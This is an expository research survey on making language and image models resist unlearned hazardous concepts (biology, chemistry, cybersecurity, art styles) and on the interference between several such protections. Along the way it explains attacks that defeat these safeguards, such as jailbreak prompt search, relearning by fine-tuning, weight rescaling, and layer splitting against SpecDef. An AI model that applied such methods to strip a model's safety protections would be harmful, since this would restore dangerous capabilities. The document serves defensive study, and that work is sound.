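# Protecting language models against several restricted concepts at once

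## What it means to protect a model against several concepts

A large language model is a neural network that produces text. Its weights, the billions of numbers that training adjusts, store its knowledge. Training on text from across the internet gives the model some knowledge that a developer may not want to give every user, such as how to make a virus more dangerous or how to write an exploit for a web browser. A protection is any change to the model meant to stop it from producing such content or relearning it later.

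A developer about to release a model may want to protect it against hazardous biology, hazardous chemistry and offensive cybersecurity. Each of these is a concept, a bounded kind of content or skill that the developer restricts. A concept can also be much narrower, such as one painter's style. A single set of weights has to carry all three protections. If the developer released three copies, each protected against one field, a user who wanted help with chemistry would download the copy protected against biology. Releasing only one of the copies would leave two fields unprotected. Because the protections share weights, protecting one concept can strengthen or weaken the protection of another. This effect is called interference.

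The developer also can't count on protection against one concept to cover the others. Zheng and Yeh (2024), in *Multi-concept Model Immunization through Differentiable Model Merging*, applied a single-concept method to an image generator. It made Van Gogh's style hard to relearn but had no effect on Monet's or Picasso's. The experiment involved only three painters, and language models may behave differently from image models.

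### Fine-tuning, adapters and data

Fine-tuning is further training of a finished model on a smaller dataset. Whoever does it gives the model prompts X with desired responses Y, measures with a loss function L how far the model's outputs fall from those responses, and adjusts the weights θ step by step to bring the loss down. In symbols, the aim is to find the θ that minimises

E₍X,Y₎∼D [ L(M_θ(X), Y) ],

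where D is the dataset and M_θ is the model with weights θ. The procedure is the same whether D holds legal contracts or recipes for nerve agents. Relearning is the recovery of a restricted concept through fine-tuning.

Adjusting every weight takes a lot of memory, so many users train a LoRA (low-rank adaptation) adapter instead. They freeze the original weight matrix W, with n rows and d columns, and train only an added change Δ = AB. A has n rows and r columns, B has r rows and d columns, and r is far smaller than n or d. For a matrix with 4,096 rows and columns and r = 16, the adapter has 131,072 numbers, less than 1 per cent of the almost 16.8 million in W. This low memory requirement matters for protection. Zheng and Yeh (2023) found in *IMMA* that a LoRA adapter brought erased artistic styles back into an image generator after a few passes over only 20 training images per style.

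The developer uses a forget set to represent what the model should lose and a retain set to represent what it must keep. Each concept has its own forget set, and these sets can conflict. For example, a paper on the biochemistry of toxins might be harmless background for one field but belong to the forget set of another.

A task vector is a model's weights after fine-tuning on a task minus its weights before. Model merging combines the weights or adapters of several separately trained models into one model. Merging is an obvious way to combine three protected copies into a single model, but experiments are needed to show whether each protection survives.

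### WMDP, a test for three fields

Much of the work on language models measures hazardous knowledge with WMDP, the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy benchmark. *The WMDP Benchmark* (Li, Pan and colleagues, 2024) describes a set of 4,157 multiple-choice questions, with 1,520 on biosecurity, 2,225 on cybersecurity and 412 on chemical security. The conference version has 3,668 questions, as does the version that Inspect Evals, a public collection of tests for language models, distributes today, so scores from the 4,157-question and 3,668-question versions are not strictly comparable.

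Each question has four options, so guessing gives 25 per cent. Academics and technical consultants wrote the questions, and at least two experts from different organisations checked each one. The questions deliberately avoid the most hazardous knowledge and instead cover its precursors, neighbouring topics, or single components of a weapon. The team also removed whatever its experts flagged as sensitive. A low score suggests that a model lacks the knowledge to help an attacker, but a high score is weaker evidence that it could help, since a model can recall the separate facts and still be unable to combine them into a working plan.

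The team used 122 sensitive biosecurity questions that it had removed and kept private to check the proxy. Two models scored about the same on these as on the public biosecurity questions, both before and after unlearning. The team did not do this check for the other fields.

### Refusing, unlearning and immunising

Refusal training teaches a model to decline certain requests, but the knowledge stays in the weights, so a cleverly built prompt can still bring it out.

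Unlearning changes a trained model so that it no longer shows knowledge of a concept. Li, Pan and colleagues did this with a method they called CUT (the conference version presents RMU instead). CUT pushes the model's internal activations on text from the forget set in a direction that represents a novice's ignorance, while keeping its activations on text from the retain set close to their old values. To cover two fields in one run, the team alternated updates between biology and cybersecurity. This is called joint unlearning, as opposed to sequential unlearning, which finishes one field before starting the other. On Zephyr-7B, a small open model, accuracy fell from 65.5 to 29.3 per cent in biosecurity and from 42.9 to 24.9 per cent in cybersecurity, both close to what guessing would give.

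The same team also ran an automated search for prompts that break a model's safeguards. The search succeeded in fewer than 50 steps against Yi-34B, a larger model with ordinary refusal training, but had produced only gibberish after 2,500 steps against the unlearned version. The comparison used one prompt per field, so it is more an illustration of the difference between refusing and unlearning than a measurement.

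Fine-tuning is another matter. When Li, Pan and colleagues unlearned cybersecurity from Mistral-7B and then fine-tuned it on a cybersecurity corpus, its score on the restricted questions recovered. (Their text describes the corpus as the retain set and their figure caption as the forget set. The first would be the more worrying, as it would mean that fairly ordinary computing text was enough.)

Immunisation addresses this weakness by changing the model before release so that later fine-tuning on a restricted concept fails or becomes difficult. Most methods simulate an attack. They briefly fine-tune the model on the restricted concept, measure the resulting loss, adjust the starting weights to increase it, and repeat. Immunisation usually supplements unlearning, because there is little point in blocking the recovery of something the model still knows.

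### What a user can change

How much protection a model needs depends on what its users can do to it.

Some users can only send queries. They receive text, sometimes with the scores the model gave to alternative words, but the weights stay with the provider. Refusal and unlearning help here, but immunisation doesn't, because these users can't fine-tune the model. The provider can also keep more than one version. Li, Pan and colleagues propose giving vetted virologists or security researchers the full model and everyone else the unlearned one. The version for everyone else must still be protected against all three fields, so three copies protected against one field each would not be enough.

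A fine-tuning service gives the user more influence over the model. The user supplies the training data and pays for the training, and the provider runs it. The user can train the model towards a restricted concept but never holds the weights, so the provider can still act afterwards, for example by unlearning the hazardous fields again before serving the customised model.

With open weights, the user controls everything, including the fine-tuning data, the learning rate, the kind and size of adapter, and the weights from which training starts (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026, *Model Immunization Cannot Reliably Protect Models from Harmful Adaptation*). An attacker can multiply some matrices in an attention layer by a constant and divide others by it. The layer still computes exactly what it did before, but the same LoRA update now acts more strongly through some matrices and more weakly through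 others. The developer has to finalise the protection before release and cannot respond to any of these changes. When Li, Wang and colleagues varied such choices, four immunisation methods lost much of their effect, mostly in tests on image generators and image classifiers. An attacker who steals the weights has the same control as a user of an openly released model.

### Four conditions for immunisation

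In *Immunization against harmful fine-tuning attacks*, Rosati, Wehner and colleagues (2024) set out the conditions an immunised language model should satisfy. They assume an attacker who can afford to fine-tune a model but not to train one from scratch. Their formulas use a single harmful dataset. With several concepts, each condition becomes harder to meet, or at least harder to check.

Resistance comes first. The developer chooses a measure of harmfulness f and a highest acceptable value φ. Writing M*ₜ for the immunised model after t steps of fine-tuning on the harmful dataset D, strong resistance means that

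f(M*ₜ, D) ≤ φ for every t,

so that no amount of fine-tuning makes the model harmful. Weak resistance asks only that the attacker need more steps than the budget allows. For several concepts there has to be a dataset Dᵢ and a threshold φᵢ for each concept i, and the inequality has to hold for all of them. Weak resistance is then only as good as the cheapest concept. If biology takes 5,000 steps to relearn and chemistry takes 100, an attacker who wants chemistry pays for 100. Someone testing the model should also fine-tune it on a mixture of the fields, and should check whether relearning one of them brings back another.

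Stability means that the model keeps its performance on harmless tasks. Formally, g(M*₀, D_ref) ≈ g(M₀, D_ref), where g measures ability, D_ref is a harmless reference dataset, M₀ is the model before immunisation, M*₀ is the immunised model, and neither has yet been fine-tuned. Rosati and colleagues add that the immunised model should not become easier to break with hostile prompts. Every restricted concept is closely related to harmless ones, and an average over many subjects can hide damage to them. In the unlearning experiment on Zephyr-7B, the overall score on MMLU, a broad test of school and university subjects, fell only from 58.5 to 57.0 per cent, but virology fell from 52.4 to 22.9 and computer security from 63.0 to 50.0. A developer who restricts three fields therefore needs a harmless reference set close to each.

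Generalisation matters because the developer will not have the attacker's data. In-domain generalisation means that a protection built on some examples of a concept also holds against fine-tuning on different examples of the same concept. Cross-domain generalisation means that it also holds against a different kind of harm. A developer protecting several concepts needs in-domain generalisation for every one of them. Cross-domain generalisation would reduce the work, since protecting two fields could also protect a third, but nothing in the WMDP results suggests that this happens. Li, Pan and colleagues left chemistry out of the unlearning because they were unsure that the benefit would outweigh the damage to general ability. Accuracy in the other two fields dropped to near guessing, while chemistry on Zephyr-7B fell only from 44.2 to 40.5 per cent. This was a test of unlearning, with no attacker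 fine-tuning the model afterwards, so it bears on immunisation only indirectly.

An immunised model is trainable if fine-tuning it on a harmless dataset brings it to about the same performance as the original model, in about the same number of steps. Rosati and colleagues treat this condition as optional, because a model that nobody can fine-tune is still safe from harmful fine-tuning. But they also give a good reason to meet it, which is that users with harmless projects would otherwise want to undo the protection themselves. Li, Wang and colleagues make it one of their three basic requirements. The condition is harder to meet when a model is protected against several concepts, because more harmless tasks are close to something restricted. A model that resists learning hazardous biology, chemistry and cyber knowledge should still be able to learn to summarise clinical trials, predict the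 solubility of a drug and find bugs in a company's code.

### Measuring protection concept by concept

The similarity gap ratio, or SGR, puts a number on resistance. Zheng and Yeh's *IMMA* defined it for image generators, where the score is the similarity between a model's pictures and reference pictures of the restricted concept. The same arithmetic works for any score on which higher means better relearning:

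SGR = 100 × (U_original − U_immunised) / U_original

U is the score a model reaches after fine-tuning on the restricted concept. U_original is the score for the model without immunisation, and U_immunised is the score for the model with it, after the same fine-tuning. If the measure comparing these two scores is zero, immunisation gives no protection. If it is negative, the immunised model relearns the concept better than the original.

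These ratios can mislead readers in two ways. First, they depend on when fine-tuning stops. In their work on several concepts, Zheng and Yeh compared artistic styles after 400 steps, but a model that relearns slowly can look well protected at step 400 and have no protection left later. Second, a model that guesses at random still gets about 25 per cent on four-option questions, so if the original model relearns to 60 per cent, the ratio for random guessing is 58, not 100.

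Zheng and Yeh average the ratios across concepts. Suppose a model relearns each of three concepts to a score of 60 out of 100 without immunisation, and to scores of 20, 20 and 63 with it.

| Concept | U_original | U_immunised | SGR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biology | 60 | 20 | 67 |
| Chemistry | 60 | 20 | 67 |
| Cybersecurity | 60 | 63 | −5 |
| Mean | | | 43 |

The model gives no protection against an attacker who wants cybersecurity, even though its mean of 43 suggests decent protection. That attacker does slightly better than with the original model. A different model, on which attackers relearn all three concepts to about 34, has the same mean but gives some protection for every concept.

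When fields differ in size, pooling all of a benchmark's questions into one accuracy can hide a failure in a small field even more than averaging across fields does. In the 4,157-question version of WMDP, more than half of the questions are on cybersecurity and about a tenth are on chemistry, so a model could completely relearn chemistry with little change in its pooled accuracy. Reports of protection against several concepts should give the lowest ratio alongside the mean and name the concept it belongs to.

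## Mathematical results on slow relearning and on interference

Most immunisation theory is about how many steps an attacker needs to relearn a concept, and it treats one concept at a time. Interference is a separate question with simpler mathematics, at least for a single small step.

### Curvature and the speed of fine-tuning

An attacker using gradient descent repeatedly computes the gradient ∇L of the loss on the harmful data and changes the weights by −η∇L, where η is the learning rate. The gradient points in the direction in which the loss rises fastest. The Hessian, the matrix of the loss's second derivatives, gives the curvature of the loss, or how quickly the gradient changes as the weights move in each direction. For a bowl-shaped loss, the Hessian's largest singular value, σ_max, is the curvature in the most sharply curved direction, and its smallest, σ_min, is the curvature in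 the flattest. The condition number is their ratio, κ = σ_max / σ_min.

A large κ slows training because the same learning rate η applies in every direction. Take the loss L(x, y) = ½(1000x² + y²), which has weights x and y, a minimum at (0, 0) and κ = 1000. If η is above 2/1000, each step overshoots x = 0 and lands farther from it than before, so training diverges. At the safe rate of 1/1000, each step reduces y by only a thousandth of its current value.

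A classical bound makes this general. Suppose the loss is strongly convex, meaning that its curvature stays above some positive value in every direction, and that the attacker uses the learning rate 1/σ_max. If dₜ is the distance from the weights after t steps to the best weights, then

dₜ² ≤ (1 − 1/κ)ᵗ d₀².

With κ = 10, the factor after 100 steps is 0.9¹⁰⁰, or about 0.00003, so the attacker's training has nearly converged. With κ = 1000, it is 0.999¹⁰⁰, or about 0.90, and takes about 10,500 steps to fall to 0.00003.

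Zheng, Bai and colleagues (2025) based a definition of immunisation on this bound in *Model Immunization from a Condition Number Perspective*. In their setting, the attacker freezes the part of the model that turns inputs into features and trains only a linear layer on top, with a squared-error loss. The feature extractor is a matrix θ, so the Hessian is θᵀKθ, where K = XᵀX summarises how the inputs X vary. The extractor counts as immunised if, compared with the raw inputs, it makes κ far larger for the harmful task and no larger for the harmless task, and if it preserves performance on the harmless task.

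Whether such an extractor exists depends on the data, which Zheng and colleagues trace to the angles between the singular vectors of the harmful and the harmless K. If the two matrices are the same, so are the two Hessians, and no extractor can make learning slow on one task and fast on the other. Hazardous and ordinary biology may be close to this case.

To raise κ, Zheng and colleagues add a penalty term to training. They prove that a small enough gradient step on this term alone increases κ if the smallest singular value is unique. The proof covers linear models with one harmful task, but they also tried the method on image classifiers.

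The definition allows immunisation against one concept to speed up the relearning of another. Suppose there are two input features, and the extractor multiplies the second by some factor. The table gives the diagonal entries of K for three invented datasets (the other entries are zero) and the resulting κ.

| Data | Entries of K | κ on raw inputs | κ, second feature × 10 | κ, second feature × 100 |
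|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmless | 100, 1 | 100 | 1 | 100 |
| Concept A | 1, 1 | 1 | 100 | 10,000 |
| Concept B | 50, 1 | 50 | 2 | 200 |

A factor of 10 raises κ for concept A and makes the harmless task easier, but it lowers κ for B from 50 to 2, which helps an attacker who wants B. A factor of 100 raises κ for both concepts and leaves the harmless task unchanged. Joint protection is therefore possible in this toy case, but a developer who checked only A would be satisfied with the factor of 10 and miss it. The protection is also weak, because an attacker who can divide the second feature by 100 removes it.

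### Why a slow bound does not prove slow learning

In *Model Immunization Beyond Condition Numbers*, Nguyen, Le and colleagues (2026) argue that the classical bound does not show that relearning is slow. It is an upper bound on how much the attacker still has to relearn, so the attacker may finish quickly even if the bound falls slowly.

For example, the two-weight loss above is 500.5 at the starting point (1, 1). One step of gradient descent at the rate 1/1000 takes x to 0 and y to 0.999, and the loss drops to 0.499. The attacker has removed 99.9 per cent of the loss, although κ is 1000 and the squared distance has only halved. The harmful loss fell this quickly because it was steep at the start. An attacker cares about the loss, or really about what the model can then do, and much less about the remaining distance.

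To show that learning is slow, one needs a lower bound on the loss that remains. Nguyen and colleagues prove one. Write Gₜ for the gap between the harmful loss after t steps and its lowest possible value. If κ > 2 and η lies between 1/(κσ_max) and 2/σ_max, then

Gₜ₊₁ ≥ (1 − 1/κ)^(3(t+1)) G₀ − c Σᵢ (1 − 1/κ)^(3(t−i)) ‖∇L(θᵢ)‖²,

where c = (η − 1/(κσ_max))(1 − 1/κ²), θᵢ are the weights after i steps and the sum runs over i from 0 to t. (Their statement starts the sum at i = 1, but the recursion in their proof gives i = 0. The difference matters, because the missing term is the gradient at the released weights.) A similar bound covers smaller learning rates.

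The developer can therefore strengthen the bound in two ways. A large κ keeps the first term close to G₀, and small harmful gradients keep the subtracted term low. Nguyen and colleagues call a region with small gradients a plateau. For example, with σ_max = 1, κ = 1000, η = 1 and G₀ = 1, the first term is 0.74 after 100 steps. If the squared size of the gradient never exceeds 0.002, the subtracted term is at most 0.17, and at least 57 per cent of the gap remains. If the squared size is 0.01 throughout, the right-hand side is negative and the bound gives no guarantee, even though κ is still 1000.

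A small gradient might seem to mean that the model has nearly learned the harmful task already. Nguyen and colleagues answer this with a pair of inequalities that hold under the same assumptions:

‖∇L‖² / (2σ_max) ≤ G ≤ ‖∇L‖² / (2σ_min).

With a squared gradient of 0.002 and the same curvatures, the gap could be anywhere from 0.001 to 1. Only a σ_min well above zero would guarantee a small gap, and immunisation lowers σ_min. In a bowl-shaped loss, the developer can therefore have a plateau far from the bottom only if some direction is very flat.

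The theorem is a better guide than the classical bound, but its assumptions are far from real fine-tuning. It assumes that the curvature lies between the same two positive values everywhere, that a lowest point exists, and that the attacker uses plain gradient descent on the whole dataset at every step. The loss of a language model is not convex, and attackers train on small random batches. They also usually use Adam, an optimiser that divides each weight's update by the recent size of its gradients. If immunisation shrinks all the gradients by the same factor, Adam's steps barely change. This is a concern for the plateau argument, and only experiments can show how much it matters. Nguyen and colleagues used a version of Adam in their attacks, so those tests go beyond what the theorem covers.

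The theorem also requires the gradients to stay small at every step of the attacker's path, but BECON, the algorithm Nguyen and colleagues derive from it, flattens the harmful loss only in a small neighbourhood of the released weights. Even when all the assumptions hold, the theorem supports only a claim about delay, because the guaranteed gap shrinks as the attacker takes more steps.

### How an attacker can remove high curvature

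If a defence relies on curvature alone, an attacker with full access to the weights can remove it by removing the curvature. Rosati, Zeng and colleagues (2026) prove a version of this for one of their own defences in *Limits of Convergence-Rate Control for Open-Weight Safety*.

Their defence, SpecDef, multiplies the largest singular values of a few weight matrices by a large factor α and inserts a new layer after each matrix to undo the multiplication. In the simplest case, a layer that multiplies its input by 2 becomes one that multiplies by 20,000 followed by one that divides by 10,000. The model's outputs stay the same, but the loss curves very sharply in some directions. Training then diverges unless the attacker uses a learning rate so low that the updates have no practical effect.

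The attack reverses this method by replacing a matrix whose largest singular value is M with a product of k matrices whose largest singular values are only M^(1/k). Rosati and colleagues prove that doing this throughout a network with n layers requires at most (k − 1)n extra linear layers. If M is a million, splitting the matrix into three factors reduces the largest singular value of each to 100. If the developer raises M to a trillion, the attacker needs six factors to reach the same value. The developer must therefore increase the multiplier exponentially to force a linear increase in the number of layers the attacker adds.

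The theorem concerns singular values, and experiments on language models show that restoring these values also restores training speed. Rosati and colleagues took a Llama-3.1-8B model with biosecurity knowledge unlearned and applied SpecDef to one layer with α = 10⁹. Relearning then diverged within 10 steps. After they added three layers, the model reached 61 per cent on WMDP's biosecurity questions in 30 steps, compared with 80 steps for the model without SpecDef. Undoing the defence on every layer takes more memory and time. On a 360-million-parameter model with α = 10⁷, it raised memory use from 1.63 to 9.30 gigabytes and the time per step from 2.7 to 7.5 seconds. That might deter a casual user but would probably not deter a well-funded group.

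Rosati and colleagues also prove that, in feed-forward networks with bounded inputs and well-behaved activation functions, changing the weight matrices is the only way to raise the largest curvature without limit. They conclude that their attack works against any method that slows convergence, not only SpecDef. This conclusion seems a little too strong for the plateau lever, which needs small gradients as well as high curvature. They do argue that flattening the loss on its own fails, because the attacker can respond with a higher learning rate. In the theorem of Nguyen and colleagues, however, high curvature in other directions prevents that response by capping the learning rate. An attacker who could first remove the high curvature would lift the cap, but it is unclear how well splitting layers would work against moderate curvature that comes from ordinary training.

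SpecDef slows training on all data, so a developer can cover biology, chemistry and cybersecurity together without a forget set for any of them. For the same reason, it blocks harmless fine-tuning, and so fails the condition that an immunised model should remain trainable. Rosati and colleagues suggest that future work could tie particular singular values to particular kinds of data. This would make the method selective, but it would also bring back the problem of interference.

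### Interference between two protections

Let P_A and P_B be the protection losses of two concepts, meaning the quantities that training lowers in order to protect each one. They may be unlearning losses, or immunisation losses computed after a simulated attack. Let g_A and g_B be their gradients at the current weights. A training step on B changes the weights by −ηg_B, and for a small step the effect on A is

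change in P_A ≈ −η g_A·g_B.

If the two gradients point in broadly the same direction, their dot product is positive and protecting B also helps protect A, but if they point in opposing directions, the product is negative and protecting B raises A's protection loss.

If g_A = (1, 0), g_B = (−0.6, 0.8) and η = 0.1, then g_A·g_B = −0.6, so the step on B raises A's loss by 0.06. The same step lowers B's loss by η‖g_B‖² = 0.10.

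The developer can avoid this damage by projection, which removes the part of g_B that lies along g_A and leaves (0, 0.8). A step along this vector does not change A's loss to first order, and B's loss falls by 0.064 instead of 0.10. Projection keeps a share 1 − cos²φ of B's gain, where φ is the angle between the gradients. That share is 64 per cent here and would be zero if the gradients were exactly opposed.

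Belieni, Erthal and colleagues (2026), in *Preserving Utility in Continual LLM Unlearning via Orthogonal Projections*, derive a condition of this kind for language models that receive one unlearning request after another. They want each earlier forget loss to stay near its value when that request was finished. They rule out decreases as well as increases, because suppressing an old topic further reduces general ability for no agreed benefit. For hazardous knowledge, a developer might prefer to keep any extra forgetting of an earlier topic that a later request causes. If g_B were (0.6, 0.8), the plain step would lower A's loss by 0.06 and B's by 0.10, and projection would remove all of A's reduction and part of B's.

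In the setting of Belieni and colleagues, interference can also come from the retain set. Each update combines a forget loss for the new topic with a retain loss, and a step on the retain loss can revive an old topic, so they project the whole update.

These results hold only for small steps. The next term in the approximation is ½ΔᵀH_AΔ, where Δ is the change in the weights and H_A is the Hessian of P_A. In the example, the projected step is Δ = (0, −0.08). If P_A has curvature 10 in the second direction, this step raises A's loss by 0.032, about half of the damage that projection was meant to avoid. g_A also changes over thousands of steps, so a developer who stored it at the start would be projecting against an outdated direction.

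Storing and recomputing such gradients takes a lot of memory and compute in a large model, so Belieni and colleagues work with the inputs to each layer instead. If a linear layer has weights W and receives an input x, a change ΔW affects its output only through ΔW x. So if ΔW x = 0 for every input that the earlier forget sets produce at that layer, the change cannot interfere with them to first order. For each layer, their method stores a small set of directions V that cover those inputs and replaces the new gradient G with G(I − VVᵀ).

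The protection is exact for steps of any size under stricter conditions: all trainable parameters are linear weights, every update respects the projection, and the stored directions cover an old forget example's inputs at every layer. The example enters the first layer unchanged, and the update has no effect on that input, so the layer's output is the same as before. The second layer then receives the same input as before, and the same reasoning applies to each later layer. Belieni and colleagues acknowledge that these conditions are not fully met in practice. They keep only the main directions, paraphrases of the forgotten text may fall outside them, and low-precision arithmetic leaves small errors that can build up.

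A layer also has a limited number of independent directions to divide among the concepts. A layer with 4,096 inputs has 4,096 of them, so if each concept took up 1,500, the first two would leave about 1,100 for the third.

### Proofs for several concepts

A brief search of the literature found no proof that a model can resist relearning several concepts at once, though one may exist. The nearest result is the exact guarantee of Belieni and colleagues, which covers any number of requests. But it preserves the outputs that the developer has already achieved, and an attacker who fine-tunes the released model has no reason to apply the projection. Preserving outputs also does not ensure that resistance to relearning is preserved, since SpecDef drastically changes the speed of fine-tuning while leaving the outputs the same.

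Separate bounds for each concept don't imply a joint bound either. Suppose relearning concept A means minimising ½(1000x² + y²) and relearning concept B means minimising ½(x² + 1000y²). Each has κ = 1000, and from a typical starting point plain gradient descent on either takes thousands of steps to get close to the best weights. The average of the two losses is ½(500.5x² + 500.5y²), which has κ = 1, and a single step at the right learning rate reaches the minimum of both. An attacker who trained on the two concepts together would learn both faster than either alone. The example is deliberately favourable to the attacker, because the two losses share a minimum. The losses for real concepts might have different minima, and training on the mixture would then lead to a compromise between them. Still, a proof of joint resistance would have to cover the mixtures of harmful data that an attacker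 could choose, as well as each dataset by itself.

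## Experiments on image models: immunising against several concepts through a merging step

There is no proof that a model can resist relearning several concepts at once, so the evidence has to come from experiments. The method built most directly for this purpose is MIMA, which Zheng and Yeh released as a preprint in December 2024 and published at AAAI, an AI conference, in 2025. It extends IMMA, their earlier method for one concept. They tested both methods on Stable Diffusion 1.4, which generates images from text prompts, so all the experimental results below concern image models.

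### How Stable Diffusion learns a concept

Stable Diffusion starts from random noise and removes it over many steps until a picture remains. To train such a model, developers add noise ε to an image x, and the network predicts that noise from the noisy image x_t, the noise level t and the prompt c. The loss is the average squared error,

L(x, c; θ) = E[ w_t ‖ε_θ(x_t, c, t) − ε‖² ],

where w_t sets how much each noise level counts. If the model can't reproduce Van Gogh's style, it predicts the noise in his paintings badly and the loss on them is high.

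The prompt affects the picture through cross-attention layers. A text encoder turns each word into a vector. Each cross-attention layer multiplies this vector by one matrix, Wᵏ, to get a key and by another, Wᵛ, to get a value. The layer computes a query for each part of the picture, and the better a word's key matches that query, the more the word's value contributes to that part.

The cross-attention layers matter for both attack and defence. In *Multi-Concept Customization of Text-to-Image Diffusion*, Kumari, Zhang and colleagues (2022) fine-tuned all the weights of Stable Diffusion on new concepts. The cross-attention layers changed much more than the others, although they hold only 5 per cent of the parameters. Training just their key and value matrices, and a new word for the concept where needed, was enough to teach the model a new object from as few as four photographs.

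### IMMA's two-level objective

IMMA treats immunisation as two optimisation problems, one inside the other. Let θ be the weights that the developer adjusts and φ the weights that the attacker trains. Depending on the attack, φ may be a LoRA adapter, the vector for a new word, or some of the model's own weights. For a restricted concept c, Zheng and Yeh look for

max over θ of L(x_I, c; θ, φ*), where φ* = argmin over φ of L(x_A, c; θ, φ).

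The inner problem simulates an attack that uses images x_A of the concept. In the outer problem, the developer searches for starting weights that leave the attacker with a high loss. The developer measures the attack on a separately drawn sample of images, x_I.

Running the simulated attack to the end in every round would take too long, so IMMA uses one gradient step per round. Each round continues from the previous round's φ so that the simulated attacker's progress accumulates. If the attacker's weights are also part of the model, IMMA copies their new values into θ before the outer step. When Zheng and Yeh removed either the carry-over of φ or the copying into θ, fine-tuning could learn the concept again. The outer step changes only the cross-attention layers.

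A simpler approach would skip the attack and just raise the loss on the restricted concept. Zheng and Yeh tried this with a wooden pot as the concept. When they then fine-tuned the model on a purse, it produced poor pictures, so the approach had damaged the model's ability to learn something harmless.

### What IMMA achieved on single concepts

For the relearning tests, Zheng and Yeh took models from which an unlearning method called ESD had removed a style or an object. They used IMMA to immunise each model with 20 images of the removed concept, then attacked it with a LoRA adapter trained on 20 different ones. For objects, an image classifier checked how often the model drew the object correctly. Without IMMA, three passes over the training images raised average accuracy on the removed object from 1.3 to 45.5 per cent, whereas with IMMA it reached only 2.2 per cent.

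| Removed object | Relearned, no IMMA | Relearned, with IMMA | Other objects, before IMMA | Other objects, after IMMA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parachute | 91.0 | 0.0 | 78.8 | 58.9 |
| Church | 73.4 | 11.8 | 82.3 | 70.0 |
| Garbage truck | 40.8 | 7.6 | 63.8 | 25.5 |
| Cassette player | 2.0 | 0.2 | 72.0 | 46.4 |
| Average of all ten | 45.5 | 2.2 | 70.6 | 49.3 |

The last two columns show a serious side effect. Immunising against one object lowered average accuracy on the other nine by 21 points, and immunising against garbage trucks lowered it by 38. Zheng and Yeh acknowledge this limitation. A developer restricting several objects could reasonably worry that the damage would add up. The cassette player result is uninformative because the attack barely worked even without IMMA.

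For artistic styles, they used the similarity gap ratio with three measures of similarity between pictures. Their results for eight artists average 23.8 per cent with LPIPS, 5.9 with CLIP and 24.1 with DINO, slightly higher than the averages given in their text. All three measures come from neural networks, but they respond to different features of a picture, so a ratio is hard to interpret without knowing which measure was used. In a survey, all 30 participants judged the pictures from models without IMMA to be better and closer to the artist's style.

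IMMA had a smaller effect on nudity, where the attack undid only part of the unlearning even without IMMA. After the attacker fine-tuned on 50 images, the model without IMMA still generated about 60 per cent fewer detected instances of nudity than the original Stable Diffusion, and the model with IMMA generated about 80 per cent fewer.

Zheng and Yeh also tested three personalisation attacks, in which a user teaches the model a particular object from four to six photographs. The average DINO ratios were 36.6 per cent for Textual Inversion, which trains only the vector for a new word; 12.0 per cent for DreamBooth, which trains some of the model's own weights; and 27.7 per cent for DreamBooth with a LoRA adapter. Two of the ten objects, a chair and a lighthouse, had negative ratios under DreamBooth. DreamBooth had failed to learn these objects even from the ordinary model, so the negative ratios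 compare two failed attacks and don't show that immunisation helped the attacker.

### Measuring whether the model can still learn other things

Zheng and Yeh measured trainability on harmless concepts with the relative similarity gap ratio, or RSGR:

RSGR = 100 × (M_other − M_target) / M_other.

M_target is the similarity between the ordinary and immunised models' pictures after both models are fine-tuned on the restricted concept. M_other is the same similarity after fine-tuning on a harmless concept. Ideally M_target is low and M_other is high, because immunisation has made no difference to the harmless concept. Average RSGR with DINO was 47.2 per cent for Textual Inversion, 28.3 per cent for DreamBooth and 34.9 per cent for DreamBooth with LoRA. For groups of concepts, MIMA's evaluation averages the ratio.

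A positive RSGR shows only that immunisation changed the restricted concept more than the harmless one. The ratio is 50 if M_other is 0.8 and M_target is 0.4. It is also 50 if they are 0.4 and 0.2, although the harmless concept has changed much more. The formula leaves out the user's photographs, so it can't show which of the two models learned the harmless object better. A developer would do better to compare each model's pictures with the photographs and report the loss on harmless concepts separately.

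### From one concept to several

The most obvious way to extend IMMA to several concepts is to run it on them one after another. Zheng and Yeh tried this in an appendix with a castle, a chair and a guitar. After three runs, Textual Inversion could not learn any of the three, so the later runs had not removed the earlier protections. They warned that this approach might degrade harmless concepts more than immunising against a single concept does. The trial was small and tested only Textual Inversion, which is a fairly limited attack because it does not change the model's weights.

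MIMA handles all the concepts in each round. With N restricted concepts, a round works like this:

1. Copy the current weights θ once for each concept.
2. Fine-tune copy n for one step on images of concept n. Call the result θₙ.
3. Merge the N copies into one model, θ̂.
4. Measure the loss of θ̂ on every concept and add up the losses.
5. Pass the gradient of this total back through the merge to θ, and change θ in the direction that raises the total.

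In symbols, with xₙ and x′ₙ as separate samples of images of concept n,

θₙ = θ − η∇L(xₙ, cₙ; θ),

θ̂ = Merge(θ₁, …, θ_N),

θ ← θ + α∇_θ Σₙ L(x′ₙ, cₙ; θ̂).

The merged model represents one that an attacker has begun to train on every restricted concept. The developer keeps θ and discards the copies and the merged model. This differs from combining adapters in a language model, where people go on to use the merged model.

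### The merge as a constrained least-squares problem

For most weights, the merge is a plain average of the copies. For the key and value matrices, Zheng and Yeh use a formula from Kumari and colleagues, who had the opposite aim of combining concepts that separate models had learned. For example, merging a model that had learned a particular dog with one that had learned a moongate (a circular gate) was meant to produce a model that could draw the dog in front of the gate.

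Let W₀ be a key or value matrix before the simulated attack and Wₙ the same matrix in copy n. For simplicity, suppose concept n has one word, which the text encoder maps to the vector cₙ. The merged matrix W should give each word the same key or value as the copy trained on it, so Wcₙ = Wₙcₙ for every n. If the word vectors are the rows of a matrix C and the outputs Wₙcₙ are the columns of V, this condition is WCᵀ = V.

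Many matrices usually satisfy this condition. Kumari and colleagues choose the one that changes the outputs least on ordinary text, for which they use about 1,000 randomly chosen captions. If the rows of C_reg are the vectors for these captions, the problem is to

minimise ‖(W − W₀)C_regᵀ‖² subject to WCᵀ = V.

To solve it, write Δ = W − W₀ for the change, S = C_regᵀC_reg for the summary of ordinary text, and R = V − W₀Cᵀ for the difference between the outputs wanted and the outputs W₀ already gives. The quantity to minimise is the trace of ΔSΔᵀ, and the condition becomes ΔCᵀ = R. With a matrix of Lagrange multipliers Λ for the condition, setting the derivative to zero gives

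ΔS = ΛC, and so Δ = ΛCS⁻¹.

Putting this into the condition gives ΛCS⁻¹Cᵀ = R, so Λ = R(CS⁻¹Cᵀ)⁻¹. The merged matrix is therefore

W = W₀ + R(CS⁻¹Cᵀ)⁻¹CS⁻¹.

Kumari and colleagues give the same result, including both inverses. The first inverse exists if the captions cover every direction of the text vectors, and the second exists if the concepts' own vectors are also linearly independent. The problem would have no solution if two concepts had the same word vector but different desired outputs.

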